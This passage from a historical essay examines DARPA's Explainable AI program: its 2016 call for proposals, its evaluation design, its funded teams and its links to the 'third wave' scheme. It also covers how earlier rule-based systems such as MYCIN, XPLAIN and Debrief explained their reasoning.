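Here is a simple version for the bread truck, with invented numbers. A separate program covers up parts of the photograph and records the network's score each time:

| Truck | Wet tarmac | Score |
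|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.93 |
| visible | covered | 0.31 |
| covered | visible | 0.85 |
| covered | covered | 0.25 |

It then looks for a simple formula that fits these scores:

score ≈ 0.25 + 0.61 × (1 if the tarmac is visible) + 0.07 × (1 if the truck is visible)

The formula matches all four scores to within 0.01. It shows the analyst that the tarmac counted almost nine times as much as the truck. She couldn't have learned this from the 0.93 or the network's 10 million weights. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so it works on almost any model.

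The formula describes only one photograph and three altered copies, and it may be badly wrong for another photograph. The program also had to divide the picture into parts, and it would have missed the tarmac if it had covered only vehicles and buildings.

Gunning went further and suggested that a program might use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This is the weakest idea in the call, because a plausible story about why the network flagged the truck (its route, its markings, the time of day) would reassure the analyst even if it was false, and would keep her from finding out about the tarmac.

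### Interfaces and psychologists

DARPA divided the work into two "technical areas". Teams in the first would build the explainable models and their interfaces. Gunning believed that breakthroughs were more likely to come from combining machine learning with research on how people use computers, so each team needed specialists in both. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), which answered questions from prospective bidders, gave the model and the interface equal weight. A team could even keep an existing learning method and concentrate on the interface.

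The call's model for interface work was a system by Kulesza, Burnett, Wong and Stumpf (2015). They identified principles for explaining a program to its users, built a prototype on those principles, and tested how well its explanations worked. Gunning called this basic because the program was a naïve Bayesian text classifier, which treats each word in a document as a separate piece of evidence about its topic. Such a program is easy to explain by listing the words that counted most. Gunning wanted interfaces that could also handle deep networks, which have no such list. He expected users to ask follow-up questions and examine an explanation in more detail. When a bidder asked whether a single explanation without any dialogue would do, DARPA replied, "Sure, if you can provide the perfect explanation in one turn."

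The second technical area was the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted one team to summarise existing theories within a year, for the builders and the evaluator to use. The team would then turn the theories into a computational model to predict how effective an explanation would be, and check its predictions each year against the results from the builders' systems. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and such a model could have let builders discard poor explanations before testing any.

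The summary of theories grew large. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the program, has about 60 pages of bibliography. The plan for the computational model seems to have become more modest. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 describes the psychology team as developing a "theoretical" model of explanation to support the builders and the evaluator, and no longer uses the word "computational".

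### Test problems

Gunning asked each team of builders to work on one or both of two problems, *data analytics* and *autonomy*. Data analytics was the intelligence analyst's problem, which he illustrated with a video of two trucks being loaded. He wanted problems in which the explanation isn't obvious from the video alone, presumably because an analyst who can already see the answer doesn't need an explanation.

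In the autonomy problem, a drone had to explain only its high-level decisions to its operator. An operator may want to know why a drone took the northern route but has little need to know why it adjusted a rotor. Gunning suggested several simulators, including OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and one for the drone software ArduPilot.

In the 18-month first phase, teams would demonstrate their systems after 6 and 12 months, with a first evaluation between months 14 and 16. Each team would choose its own problems and set the rules for its own evaluation. That gave teams time to develop new ideas, but it also let them pick tests that suited their systems, so good results from the first phase are weak evidence. The 30-month second phase was to be stricter, with shared problems and a round of tests every 12 months.

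The evaluator would measure how accurate a system was and how much its explanations helped people. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the first evaluations. Users would work with the explainable system with its explanations, with only partial explanations, or with none, or they would work with a state-of-the-art system that couldn't produce explanations.

Comparing the explainable system with and without its explanations isolates their effect, because nothing else changes. The comparison with the state-of-the-art system is just as important because, without it, a team could build a poor classifier that was easy to explain, show that the explanations helped, and never find out that users would have done better with a more accurate system and no explanations.

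### Five groups of measures

"Measuring explanation effectiveness is a research challenge in its own right", Gunning wrote in the call. He offered the following first ideas at the briefing:

| Group | What the evaluator would measure |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How clear and how useful users think the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the system as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
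| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves users' decisions and work |
| Trust assessment | Whether users go on to trust and use the system appropriately |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | Whether users can identify and correct errors |

The groups of measures can give conflicting results. Suppose analysts read in an interface that the network flagged a truck for its unusual markings, when it was actually responding to the wet tarmac. They may find this explanation clear and useful and rate it highly. But if the evaluator shows them an unmarked truck on wet tarmac and asks them to predict the network's score, they will wrongly predict a low one. A prediction test can therefore catch a false explanation that satisfaction ratings would miss, so high ratings alone are weak evidence that users understand a system. This is a good reason to use more than one group of measures.

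Gunning hoped to make some of the testing cheap. He proposed automatic tests that builders could run as often as they liked, monthly tests with paid volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small tasks), and yearly experiments in which people did more complex work. By 2019 he was less hopeful about automatic tests. He and Aha wrote that it would be "convenient" to measure explainability automatically, but that researchers have to find out how explanations help people, which takes experiments with people. They also left error correction off their list of evaluation measures and added "explanation goodness", which scores the explanation itself against a set of criteria.

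### What DARPA left out

By August 26, 2016, DARPA had answered 51 questions from prospective bidders, and several of the answers narrowed the program. The user would be an expert in the task but not in machine learning. For the second phase, the evaluator would choose people of average expertise, and explanations didn't need to vary with each person's knowledge.

A bidder asked whether the quality of an explanation depends on what the listener already knows and believes. DARPA said no, at least for this program. That is a little surprising, because people usually explain things differently to beginners and veterans, and Gunning had told builders to consider the user's mental model of the system. The decision made the experiments simpler, since one group of users is enough if expertise doesn't matter. Some teams took more account of the user anyway. Gunning and Aha report that the team at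 the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to model the user's beliefs when choosing what to explain.

DARPA wanted explanations to give the user "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision", but didn't require them to persuade the user. This was sensible, because some of the machine's decisions will be wrong. An explanation that reveals a network flagged a truck because of wet tarmac is useful because it should leave the analyst less convinced that the truck is suspicious. DARPA also expected systems to convey how uncertain they were, which helps users decide when to disagree.

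The most important limit was DARPA's ruling that "the general problem of human-machine trust is out of scope", even though appropriate trust was part of the program's goal. Researchers could study how explanations create trust, but not the many other things that affect it, such as experience with a system or its record in tests. As a result, XAI wasn't set up to test premise 3 against its main alternative. The four conditions compare explanations with fewer explanations or none. None compares explanations with other evidence, such as a table showing how often the system failed in each kind of weather. If users did better with explanations than without them, that would show explanations help, but not that they are "essential", as Gunning had claimed.

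DARPA also answered that the whole program was unclassified, so no team could use classified data, even in the second phase. Problems for the first phase didn't have to be related to defence. DARPA didn't plan to judge systems on speed or test them on petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At the end, the builders would hand over software libraries that others could develop further for military or commercial use.

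### The budget and the eleven teams

Gunning's estimates at the briefing imply that the builders would cost between $6.4 million (8 teams at $0.8 million each) and $24 million (12 teams at $2 million each) a year. Over the planned four years, that comes to between $25.6 million and $96 million, excluding the psychology team and the evaluator. These are planning figures, not actual spending. In the call, DARPA left the size of each award open until it had seen the proposals. It eventually funded eleven teams of builders, which at the same rates would cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year.

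Seven universities and four companies or research institutes led the teams. Gunning and Aha describe their approaches and first test problems, which included the following:

| Lead organisation | Approach to explanation | First test problems |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks with extra networks or built-in structure for giving reasons | Simulated driving, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about images |
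| Charles River Analytics | A causal model inferred from experiments on a trained network | Detecting pedestrians, an Atari game |
| UCLA | Models that break a scene into parts, causes and goals | Scenes from a network of cameras, robots in virtual reality |
| Oregon State | Programs that learn what to do at marked decision points | A custom-built strategy game |
| PARC | A cognitive model that links what a network learns to human terms | A simulated drone |
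| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Atari games, simulated vehicles |
| SRI International | Deep networks that show which parts of the input they used | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Network nodes matched to concepts | Questions about images |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic models based on logic | Activities in cooking videos |
| Texas A&M | A simple model that imitates a deep one | Social media and news |
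| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to explain a decision | Images and text |

Deep explanation attracted the most effort. Gunning's later slides list six of the eleven teams under it: Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN, Oregon State, Charles River and PARC. This fits the call, where Gunning asked for several approaches to deep learning because it was so prominent.

The strategies overlapped in practice. Charles River, for example, also used a form of model induction, but treated the network as a "grey box" by looking partly inside it. Its program looks for how a network represents concepts that people have defined, then removes and restores those concepts and records how the output changes. This resembles covering up the tarmac in the photograph, except that the program changes the network's own representation, so it can test concepts that don't correspond to any one patch of the picture.

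Few of the first test problems looked military. PARC's simulated drone was close to the autonomy problem in the call, and its team planned to test the system with drone operators and analysts. Most of the other teams started with games, cooking videos and public image collections, as DARPA's rules allowed. These were practical choices for researchers who needed a lot of data they could use without security clearances, but they left the case for explanations in military work to be tested in the later evaluations.

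## Did the third-wave account come before the call?

DARPA formulated the XAI program in 2015, according to its managers. The earliest firmly dated description of the three waves seems to be a blog post from September 2016, a month after the call. The scheme could be older than the call, since DARPA's leaders may have given earlier talks about it, but the dated documents don't show this.

The order matters for judging the program. If DARPA started XAI to bring about the third wave, one measure of its success is whether it brought that wave closer. If DARPA connected the two only later, Gunning's argument about users has to stand on its own, and it could be right even if the third wave never arrives.

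| Date | Document or event | Three waves? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DARPA formulates the program, by its managers' later account | – |
| May 2, 2016 | Prabhakar speaks at the Atlantic Council | unclear |
| August 10, 2016 | Gunning's call for proposals | not in the research description |
| August 11, 2016 | Gunning's slides for bidders | no |
| August 26, 2016 | DARPA's answers to bidders | no |
| September 2016 | Blog post about Launchbury's scheme | yes |
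| October 2016 | DARPA's web page for the program | no |
| March 2016 to January 2017 | Prabhakar's slides | yes, with explainable AI in the third |
| By March 1, 2017 | Launchbury's video | yes |
| November 21, 2017, or later | Gunning's overview of DARPA's research | yes, followed by XAI |
| 2018 | DARPA's revised web page for the program | yes, with XAI as a step to the third |

### Before August 2016

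The 2015 date is uncertain. It comes from an account that the program's managers published as XAI ended in 2021, in which they wrote that DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and planning before it issued the call. That would put the start around August 2015, but Gunning didn't arrive until that December, and a biographical note in the same account puts the program's inception in 2016. Either someone else at DARPA began the work or "a year" is a round figure.

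The managers recalled starting the program because of a decade of rapid progress in machine learning, deep networks' 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, excited press coverage of superintelligent machines, and the first technical ideas for producing explanations. They didn't mention the three waves, although DARPA had been promoting the scheme for years by 2021.

Prabhakar was publicly worried about machine learning three months before the call. On May 2, 2016, she told the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, that AI was very valuable for military uses but "still quite fundamentally limited", according to Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016). She said that the best facial recognition systems beat most people on average, but that their mistakes are ones "that no human would ever" make, according to FedScoop's *DARPA director cautions on AI's limitations*. Launchbury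 later said the same of the mistake about the baby with the baseball bat. Prabhakar also urged caution about where and how people would use "this generation of artificial intelligence".

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A new wave of artificial intelligence*, a report on the same talk, adds that DARPA wanted to do more than fix these limitations. The words "new wave" hint at the three-wave account, but editors write titles, so this isn't enough to show that Prabhakar had already divided AI into three waves.

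Her slides are undated, which weakens them as evidence. They mention Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016, and describe her as DARPA's director, a post she left in January 2017. Their title, *Powerful But Limited*, fits what she said in May, so she may have used them then, but she could have given much the same talk later that year. If the slides are from May, DARPA's director was calling explainable AI a third-wave technology before the agency asked anyone to build it. By December, DARPA had already announced the program.

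### A different diagnosis in the call

Gunning wrote of "generations" of AI in the call, not waves, but that alone means little because Prabhakar had used the same word in May. Gunning described two stages in the history of AI, logical systems and then machine learning, which correspond to the first two waves. He then said that DARPA wanted "to make this new generation of AI systems explainable", so explanation would be added to the machine learning that already existed. Prabhakar counted explanation among the technologies that would come after machine learning.

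Gunning and DARPA's leaders also gave different accounts of what machine learning lacked. Launchbury said it lacked a grasp of context, which the third wave would supply by building models of the world. Gunning wrote that machine learning had succeeded because it could already "construct models of the world in [its] own internal representations", but he complained that people couldn't read them. He may have been using "models of the world" loosely, for any model that engineers fit to data. Even so, if he had set out to apply Launchbury's scheme, he would probably have mentioned somewhere in his case for the program that existing systems miss context, and he never did.

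The call does have one clear link to Launchbury's later talk, since Gunning cited Bayesian Program Learning, which Launchbury's handwriting example closely matches. Gunning also invited bidders to learn models of causal relationships, and suggested that "richer models that contain more explanatory content" might be easier to explain. Someone who wanted third-wave systems would have welcomed all of this, but it came under only one of Gunning's three strategies. Under the other two, deep explanation and model induction, a team could keep an ordinary neural network and explain its output.

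### The September blog post

The September post is by a co-founder of Cogitai, but it is unsigned and doesn't show which one. The author had heard Launchbury at a recent meeting and was a little surprised to agree with him. Launchbury was therefore describing three waves to outsiders at about the time of the call, and perhaps before it.

According to the post, AI researchers hadn't quite settled on a name for the third wave. The author called it "continual learning", which was also Cogitai's business, but described systems that would "perform contextual adaptation". DARPA's eventual name for the wave was therefore probably already in use.

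The post describes third-wave systems as learning quickly in new situations, sometimes from one example, and setting some of their own goals. It doesn't mention them explaining either the world or their own decisions. This might mean explanation was a minor part of the scheme when Launchbury presented it. But the author was giving a personal version and had a commercial reason to stress learning, so the omission is weak evidence about what Launchbury said.

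### Connecting the program to the scheme

Prabhakar is the first person known to have connected explainable AI with the third wave. In her slides, explainable AI comes first in a list of five third-wave technologies and has a slide of its own, with the example of the cat's fur, whiskers and claws.

Some of this material was probably Gunning's. He had shown the same cat at a workshop in July 2016, along with a chart of machine-learning techniques that also appears in Prabhakar's slides. Her version of the chart has the same 15 labels as the one he showed bidders in August, including obscure ones such as "AOGs" (and-or graphs, a way of breaking a scene into parts), so coincidence is very unlikely. But Gunning arranged the techniques by accuracy and explainability to show what was wrong with machine learning, while Prabhakar presented them as better algorithms that had made the second wave possible.

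Launchbury's video made the scheme widely known. The video was new when Opus Research's *DARPA's latest take on AI illuminates the course of intelligent assistance* (2017) appeared on March 1, and Technica Curiosa printed the text on March 19. The deadline for XAI proposals had passed four months earlier, and the teams would start work in May.

Gunning's overview of DARPA's AI research cites a news article of November 21, 2017, so he can't have finished it before then. It opens with the four abilities and the three waves, mostly in Prabhakar's words. He then describes four programs:

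- Big Mechanism, which builds causal models of cells
- Communicating with Computers, which Gunning also managed and which works on language and joint problem-solving
- Lifelong Learning Machines, which aims at systems that keep improving while in use
- XAI

The first three match Prabhakar's definition of the third wave almost point by point: explanatory models of the world, natural communication with people, and learning in new situations. XAI is harder to match because the definition doesn't require a system to explain its own decisions, though natural communication is the closest part.

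Prabhakar's slides date Big Mechanism and Communicating with Computers to 2015, before any dated record of the three-wave scheme. Launchbury and Prabhakar may therefore have devised the third wave partly to describe research DARPA was already funding. That would make sense at an agency where most ideas start with program managers and the leadership has to explain afterwards how they fit together.

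In this overview, Gunning described the three waves first, then gave the same argument for XAI as in 2016.

DARPA did something similar on the program's web page, which didn't mention waves in October 2016. The later version keeps nearly all of the old argument and adds that XAI is "one of a handful of current DARPA programs expected to enable" third-wave systems. DARPA revised this version between May 2018, when the teams demonstrated their first systems, and November 2018, when it expected the full evaluations. It announced AI Next in the same period, but it may have added the sentence about the third wave earlier and updated the rest later. DARPA didn't say how explaining a network's decisions would lead to third-wave systems.

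### How much does the silence prove?

Gunning may have had the three waves in mind in 2016, even though he left them out of that year's documents. He also left them out of a 36-slide program update dated November 2017, when he must have known the scheme, because his own office director's video had come out at least eight months earlier. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, which Gunning and Aha published in 2019, uses the phrase "a new wave of AI applications" only to mean a surge of new products in fields such as medicine and finance.

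Gunning seems to have used the scheme when describing DARPA's AI research as a whole and dropped it when describing XAI alone. The 2016 documents that leave it out are all about XAI alone, so one would expect its omission whether or not he knew the scheme. The different diagnosis in the call is better evidence than that omission.

### Three readings

The three-wave scheme may have motivated the program. Launchbury ran the office that proposed XAI, and Prabhakar had the final say on whether to fund it, so both could have approved it because they wanted third-wave systems. This is more plausible if her slides date from May 2016. But the managers gave other reasons, and Gunning's case for the program doesn't depend on the idea of a third wave.

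More likely, the program and the scheme grew out of the same concerns in the same office. Prabhakar worried in May 2016 that machine learning fails in ways people can't anticipate, and in August Gunning listed "When do you fail?" among the questions that users need answered. The program and the scheme also used the same chart and the same cat example, and Gunning and Launchbury admired the same approach to reading handwriting. People who work together often borrow one another's examples, so these similarities don't require either to have derived from the other.

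The remaining possibility is that DARPA fitted the program into the scheme afterwards. This describes Gunning's overview and the web page well, since both add the third wave to an older argument. But Prabhakar had connected the program to the scheme by January 2017 at the latest, before any of the teams had started work, so the third wave was not a new label for finished research.

The last two readings are compatible, and together they fit the documents best. XAI and the three-wave scheme probably had common origins, and DARPA then used the scheme to explain where XAI belonged. Launchbury's or Prabhakar's hopes for a third wave may have helped XAI win approval, but the public documents don't show that they did.

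DARPA's internal records could settle much of this. If Gunning's briefing seeking approval for the program presented XAI as a route to systems that understand context, the three-wave scheme very likely helped to motivate the program. If the briefing contained only the argument about opaque models, that would be evidence against this, although his superiors could still have had their own reasons for approving the program. The original file of Prabhakar's slides might show when she made them, and earlier versions of Launchbury's talk might show when explanation entered the scheme.

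Interviews could help establish what nobody wrote down. Gunning could say whether he brought the idea with him in December 2015 or found work on it under way, and Launchbury could say which programs he had in mind when he first described a third wave. Their memories would need checking against dated files, since the managers' account gives two different years for when the program began.

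## Could earlier AI systems explain themselves?

In the 2016 call, Gunning contrasted machine learning with early AI systems, whose traces of their inferences "became the basis for explanation". He cited five works, published between 1975 and 2004, on making early systems explainable. The earliest came from the developers of the medical program MYCIN, and two others describe military simulations. Gunning was right that early systems could produce readable traces, but the people who built and studied them found that a trace often didn't answer the user's question.

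### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which organism was causing a serious infection and which drugs to use. Its knowledge consisted largely of rules from medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which MYCIN is trying to identify an organism from a blood culture. One of the rules it uses, number 037, amounts to this:

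```
IF the organism is gram-negative
AND it is rod-shaped
AND it can live with or without oxygen
AND the patient did not catch it in hospital
THEN it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
ALSO it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)
```

Gram-negative bacteria don't retain a standard laboratory dye, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The numbers, which MYCIN's developers called certainty factors, indicate how strongly to believe each conclusion if all the conditions hold.

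MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To identify the organism, it tried Rule 003, which required the organism's category. Rule 037 could supply the category, but the program first had to establish whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could establish this, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

The doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037 in English and separated the three conditions it had already established from the one it still had to establish. A second WHY displayed Rule 003 and the larger goal of identifying the organism. The command HOW showed the basis for a conclusion. If the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, which had given this conclusion a certainty of 0.8. If she asked how it had determined that the organism was gram-negative, it displayed "You said so"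 and the number of the question she had answered.

MYCIN recorded its goals and rules as a tree, so a WHY question moved up a branch and a HOW question moved down one. Its developers had written the rules with a library of only 60 basic functions and had given each function an English template with blanks. The program could therefore translate a new rule into English as soon as someone added it.

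The doctor could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN hadn't reached. If she asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program could look for the rules that would have pointed to streptococcus and report why they hadn't applied.

MYCIN could therefore answer the first two of the six user questions that Gunning later showed bidders: why the system did something, and why it didn't do something else. It also helped with the last, how to correct an error, because an expert who disagreed with a conclusion could see which rule to change. But it could describe only its own actions and the facts it held, so it could not answer the question "When do you fail?"

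MYCIN's explanation feature began as a way to help correct errors. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help him find faults. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that doctors could use it too if the rules appeared in English. About ten years later, they surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. The survey did not test whether explanations would have improved the physicians' decisions.

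The great strength of MYCIN's explanations was that they showed the rule the program had used. A neural network's arithmetic is an equally accurate trace, but nobody can read it as a line of reasoning, so Gunning's contrast is correct on this point.

DARPA helped fund research on MYCIN's explanations about forty years before the XAI teams started work. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) lists a contract from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, an earlier name for DARPA, alongside grants from federal health agencies.

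### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, built a tutoring program called GUIDON on top of MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports that he was surprised by how little the explanations could help students.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A student who asked about it could see the rule but not the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had put the reason in because MYCIN gave the right advice without it. A student who knows the reason can remember the rule more easily and work out when to break it, for example if no other drug would save the child's life.

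MYCIN's developers had also left out how its concepts fit together, including the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The program also couldn't justify the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first, and a student could easily mistake this order for good medical practice.

Even an accurate trace could confuse a doctor. In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. By typing WHY repeatedly, the doctor could find out that MYCIN would use the answer to determine whether the patient's immune system was suppressed, and would use that to determine whether he was taking steroids. This looks backward, because steroids suppress the immune system. The rules presumably ran in this direction so that a single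 "no" would let the program skip the later questions. Some of the steps MYCIN reported were therefore there to save the doctor's time and had little to do with how disease works.

Adding the missing reasons was difficult. Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed. It was also unclear where a justification should stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. He concluded that the right amount of detail depends on the explanation's purpose and what the listener already knows. That counts against DARPA's decision in 2016 to set the listener's knowledge aside.

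Clancey also noticed that a false explanation can be useful. Medical students learned to think of bacteria as "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a good memory aid. Believing it does little harm to a student who only has to remember the sign, but a false explanation could do more harm to someone who has to check a program's reasoning.

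As a partial remedy, Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a stage of infection: the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that drinking lets organisms from the throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader had to fill in the other stages.

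He didn't recommend making MYCIN itself reason this way about every case. Doctors can't observe many of the stages directly, and experts usually go straight from the evidence to a likely diagnosis. The knowledge that makes a program efficient can therefore differ from the knowledge that makes it easy to explain, even when people wrote all of it by hand. Gunning described a similar tension in machine learning, but the rule-based systems he contrasted it with already had this problem.

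### A record of the programmer's reasons

William Swartout ran into the same problem with a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built the program, and its early explanations were English translations of its code and a trace of its steps. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows one of these explanations for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder. Three of the four steps that follow the diagnosis are record-keeping, such as adding myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". The other step sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and the doctor has to guess from this that the program is lowering the dose.

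In 1979, Swartout had learned what users wanted to know by having medical students and fellows run the program and ask him their questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program couldn't have given that answer because its code didn't include the reason. The programmers had known it, but the code worked without it, just as a person can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

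Swartout's solution, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a computer write the program and record its reasons. People supplied medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis each make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. They also supplied general principles of treatment, such as, in effect, "if a condition adds to a drug's danger, check for it and lower the dose". An automatic programmer combined the two into code that checked the patient's calcium and reduced the dose. It also recorded which fact and principle had led to each piece of code. When a doctor asked why the program was lowering the dose, the system could use that record to give the medical reason.

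XPLAIN's justifications were faithful in a way that separately written explanations aren't, because the recorded reasons had produced the code. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild large parts of the digitalis program and considered the new explanations superior, though he was judging a system he had designed.

The method takes a lot of work because people have to write down the facts and principles before the computer can write anything. It also didn't help users who misunderstood the program's questions. When the digitalis program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, one user in the 1979 trials didn't know whether "stable" included kidneys that were consistently working poorly, and an explanation of the program's reasoning wouldn't have cleared that up.

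### Explaining a simulated fighter pilot

Gunning also cited *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), in which Johnson abandoned traces of rules as a basis for explanations. Johnson wrote that explanations made from traces "tend not to be successful", citing work by Clancey and Swartout as evidence. In his view, such explanations contain too much detail about how the program works and too little about the subject or the reasons for the program's design. The system he wanted to explain, a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar, fired more than 6,000 rules in a typical mission.

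Johnson's program, Debrief, explained the simulated pilot's decisions by experimenting on them. Suppose the pilot has intercepted an enemy aircraft and started to use its weapons, and a user asks why. Debrief restores the situation at that moment from a record and reruns the decision to check that it comes out the same way. Then it removes facts one at a time and reruns the decision each time. If the pilot no longer chooses to use its weapons, the missing fact mattered to the decision.

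In this example, Debrief needed seven reruns. It found that the choice depended on several facts, including that the pilot knew the other aircraft was hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had already chosen its path of approach. It could also report that the pilot might have flown closer in a slightly different situation.

This is very close to model induction, which Gunning later proposed for learned models. TacAir-Soar consisted of rules, but Soar, the software it ran on, didn't let a program inspect its own rules. Johnson therefore had to explain the system partly from the outside, much as researchers now do with neural networks.

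Johnson's method had weaknesses that similar modern methods share. He admitted that Debrief could miss a decision's cause if the cause was the absence of something. Removing facts one at a time can also go wrong when either of two facts would have been enough for the decision, because removing one leaves the decision unchanged and so neither appears to matter.

Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. The reservists also often wanted to know why the simulated pilot believed something, such as that it had permission to attack, so he added that kind of question. He gave no measurements, so this is weak evidence that the explanations worked, but it suggests that military users were interested in them. DARPA, again under its earlier name, supported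 the research with the Naval Research Laboratory, which later evaluated the XAI program.

### Where the phrase "explainable AI" came from

The other military work that Gunning cited, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), describes a training game for Army captains called *Full Spectrum Command*. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in city fighting, then replays the mission to see what went wrong. During the replay, the player can click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the platoon. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso called this feature "Explainable AI (XAI)".

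The answers are mostly status reports. A player can learn that the platoon's mission is to clear a building and that this involves securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. But the feature can't explain why the platoon should secure the perimeter first, because the developers programmed the order without the reason. Clancey had found the same problem with the tetracycline rule two decades earlier. Van Lent and his colleagues knew about the earlier research and proposed a remedy much like Swartout's. The system would work out its tactics from first principles and could then retrace the steps.

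Early versions also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that didn't follow Army doctrine. These faults weren't apparent from watching the soldiers, which is a good argument for giving explanations to a system's developers, even though these developers hid the explanations from players. The Army funded the work and evaluated the game in 2003, but the results included nothing about the explanation feature.

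*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) says that the 2004 paper "coined the term" explainable artificial intelligence, and others have often repeated this. But van Lent co-wrote both papers, so the credit came from his own group, which offered no evidence that the phrase was new. The 2004 paper itself doesn't claim to have invented it. Swartout, Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore had already written about "explainable expert systems" in a 1991 paper that Gunning also cited. It is safest to call the 2004 paper an early use of the full phrase and its abbreviation. Gunning probably took the name from that paper, or at least knew the paper, but he applied the name to models that learn from data, while the soldiers in the game followed tasks that people had written by hand.

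### How much did machine learning take away?

Gunning was careful to call the symbols in early systems only "(somewhat)" readable. He wrote that traces were the *basis* for explanation, which is true of MYCIN. But a reader of the call could easily conclude that AI could explain itself until machine learning arrived. Clancey, Swartout, Johnson and MYCIN's developers all found that it could do so only partly.

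Even a system written by hand may not keep a readable record of the reasons for its actions. Core and colleagues give the example of simulated soldiers who always throw a grenade before entering a room. If a programmer writes this as a fixed sequence of steps, the system can report that the grenade comes first but can't explain why.

A hand-written rule may not include its reason, but someone can often supply it. A doctor could tell MYCIN's developers about tetracycline and teeth, and a soldier could tell the game's developers about grenades. By contrast, nobody chose the individual weights of a neural network for a reason, so there is nobody to ask. The difference is one of degree, because some of the physicians couldn't justify their rules either. Clancey later suggested that an accurate title for MYCIN's rules would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

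This history supports Gunning's decision to fund research on interfaces and psychology as well as on models, because MYCIN needed both even though its reasoning was readable. The program also had direct access to the earlier lessons through Clancey, who lists his work for its psychology team in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

It also suggests a limit to interpretable models such as learned lists of rules. The analyst at the supply depot can read a learned rule about trucks parked near the gate after dark as easily as a doctor could read Rule 037. But no expert wrote the truck rule, so she can't ask anyone whether thieves prefer the dark or whether the guards happened to photograph more suspicious trucks at night.

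## Why did DARPA put military users' trust at the centre?

Gunning wrote the 2016 call with two kinds of user in mind. An intelligence analyst decides which of a system's alerts to pass on, and a test operator decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Neither can check everything the system does, so each has to decide how far to trust it. By 2016 the Pentagon had reason to worry about both too little trust and too much. Its advisers thought commanders were leaving useful autonomous systems unused, and in 2003 crews had relied too heavily on such a system, with fatal results.

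### The analyst and the test operator

The analyst uses software that searches more video and imagery than people could watch. In the call, Gunning gave her three tasks: weeding out false alarms, noticing "model drift", and judging whether each recommended item supports or contradicts the hypotheses she is investigating. Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes after training, for example when a supply depot gets new trucks. Gunning expected explanations to help greatly with all three tasks.

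In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, he recalled meeting an analyst who had to put her name on the recommendations she sent forward. If one turned out to be a mistake, "she was the one that would be blamed, not the algorithm". He told a columnist for The Washington Times (2018) that even with explanations, "the numbers of false alarms are not changed". Any benefit would have to come from her recognising more of them.

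In *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an AFCEA article for military communications specialists, Gunning imagined an unmanned vehicle returning from a long mission. Its operator would want a debrief on why it had succeeded, failed or turned around.

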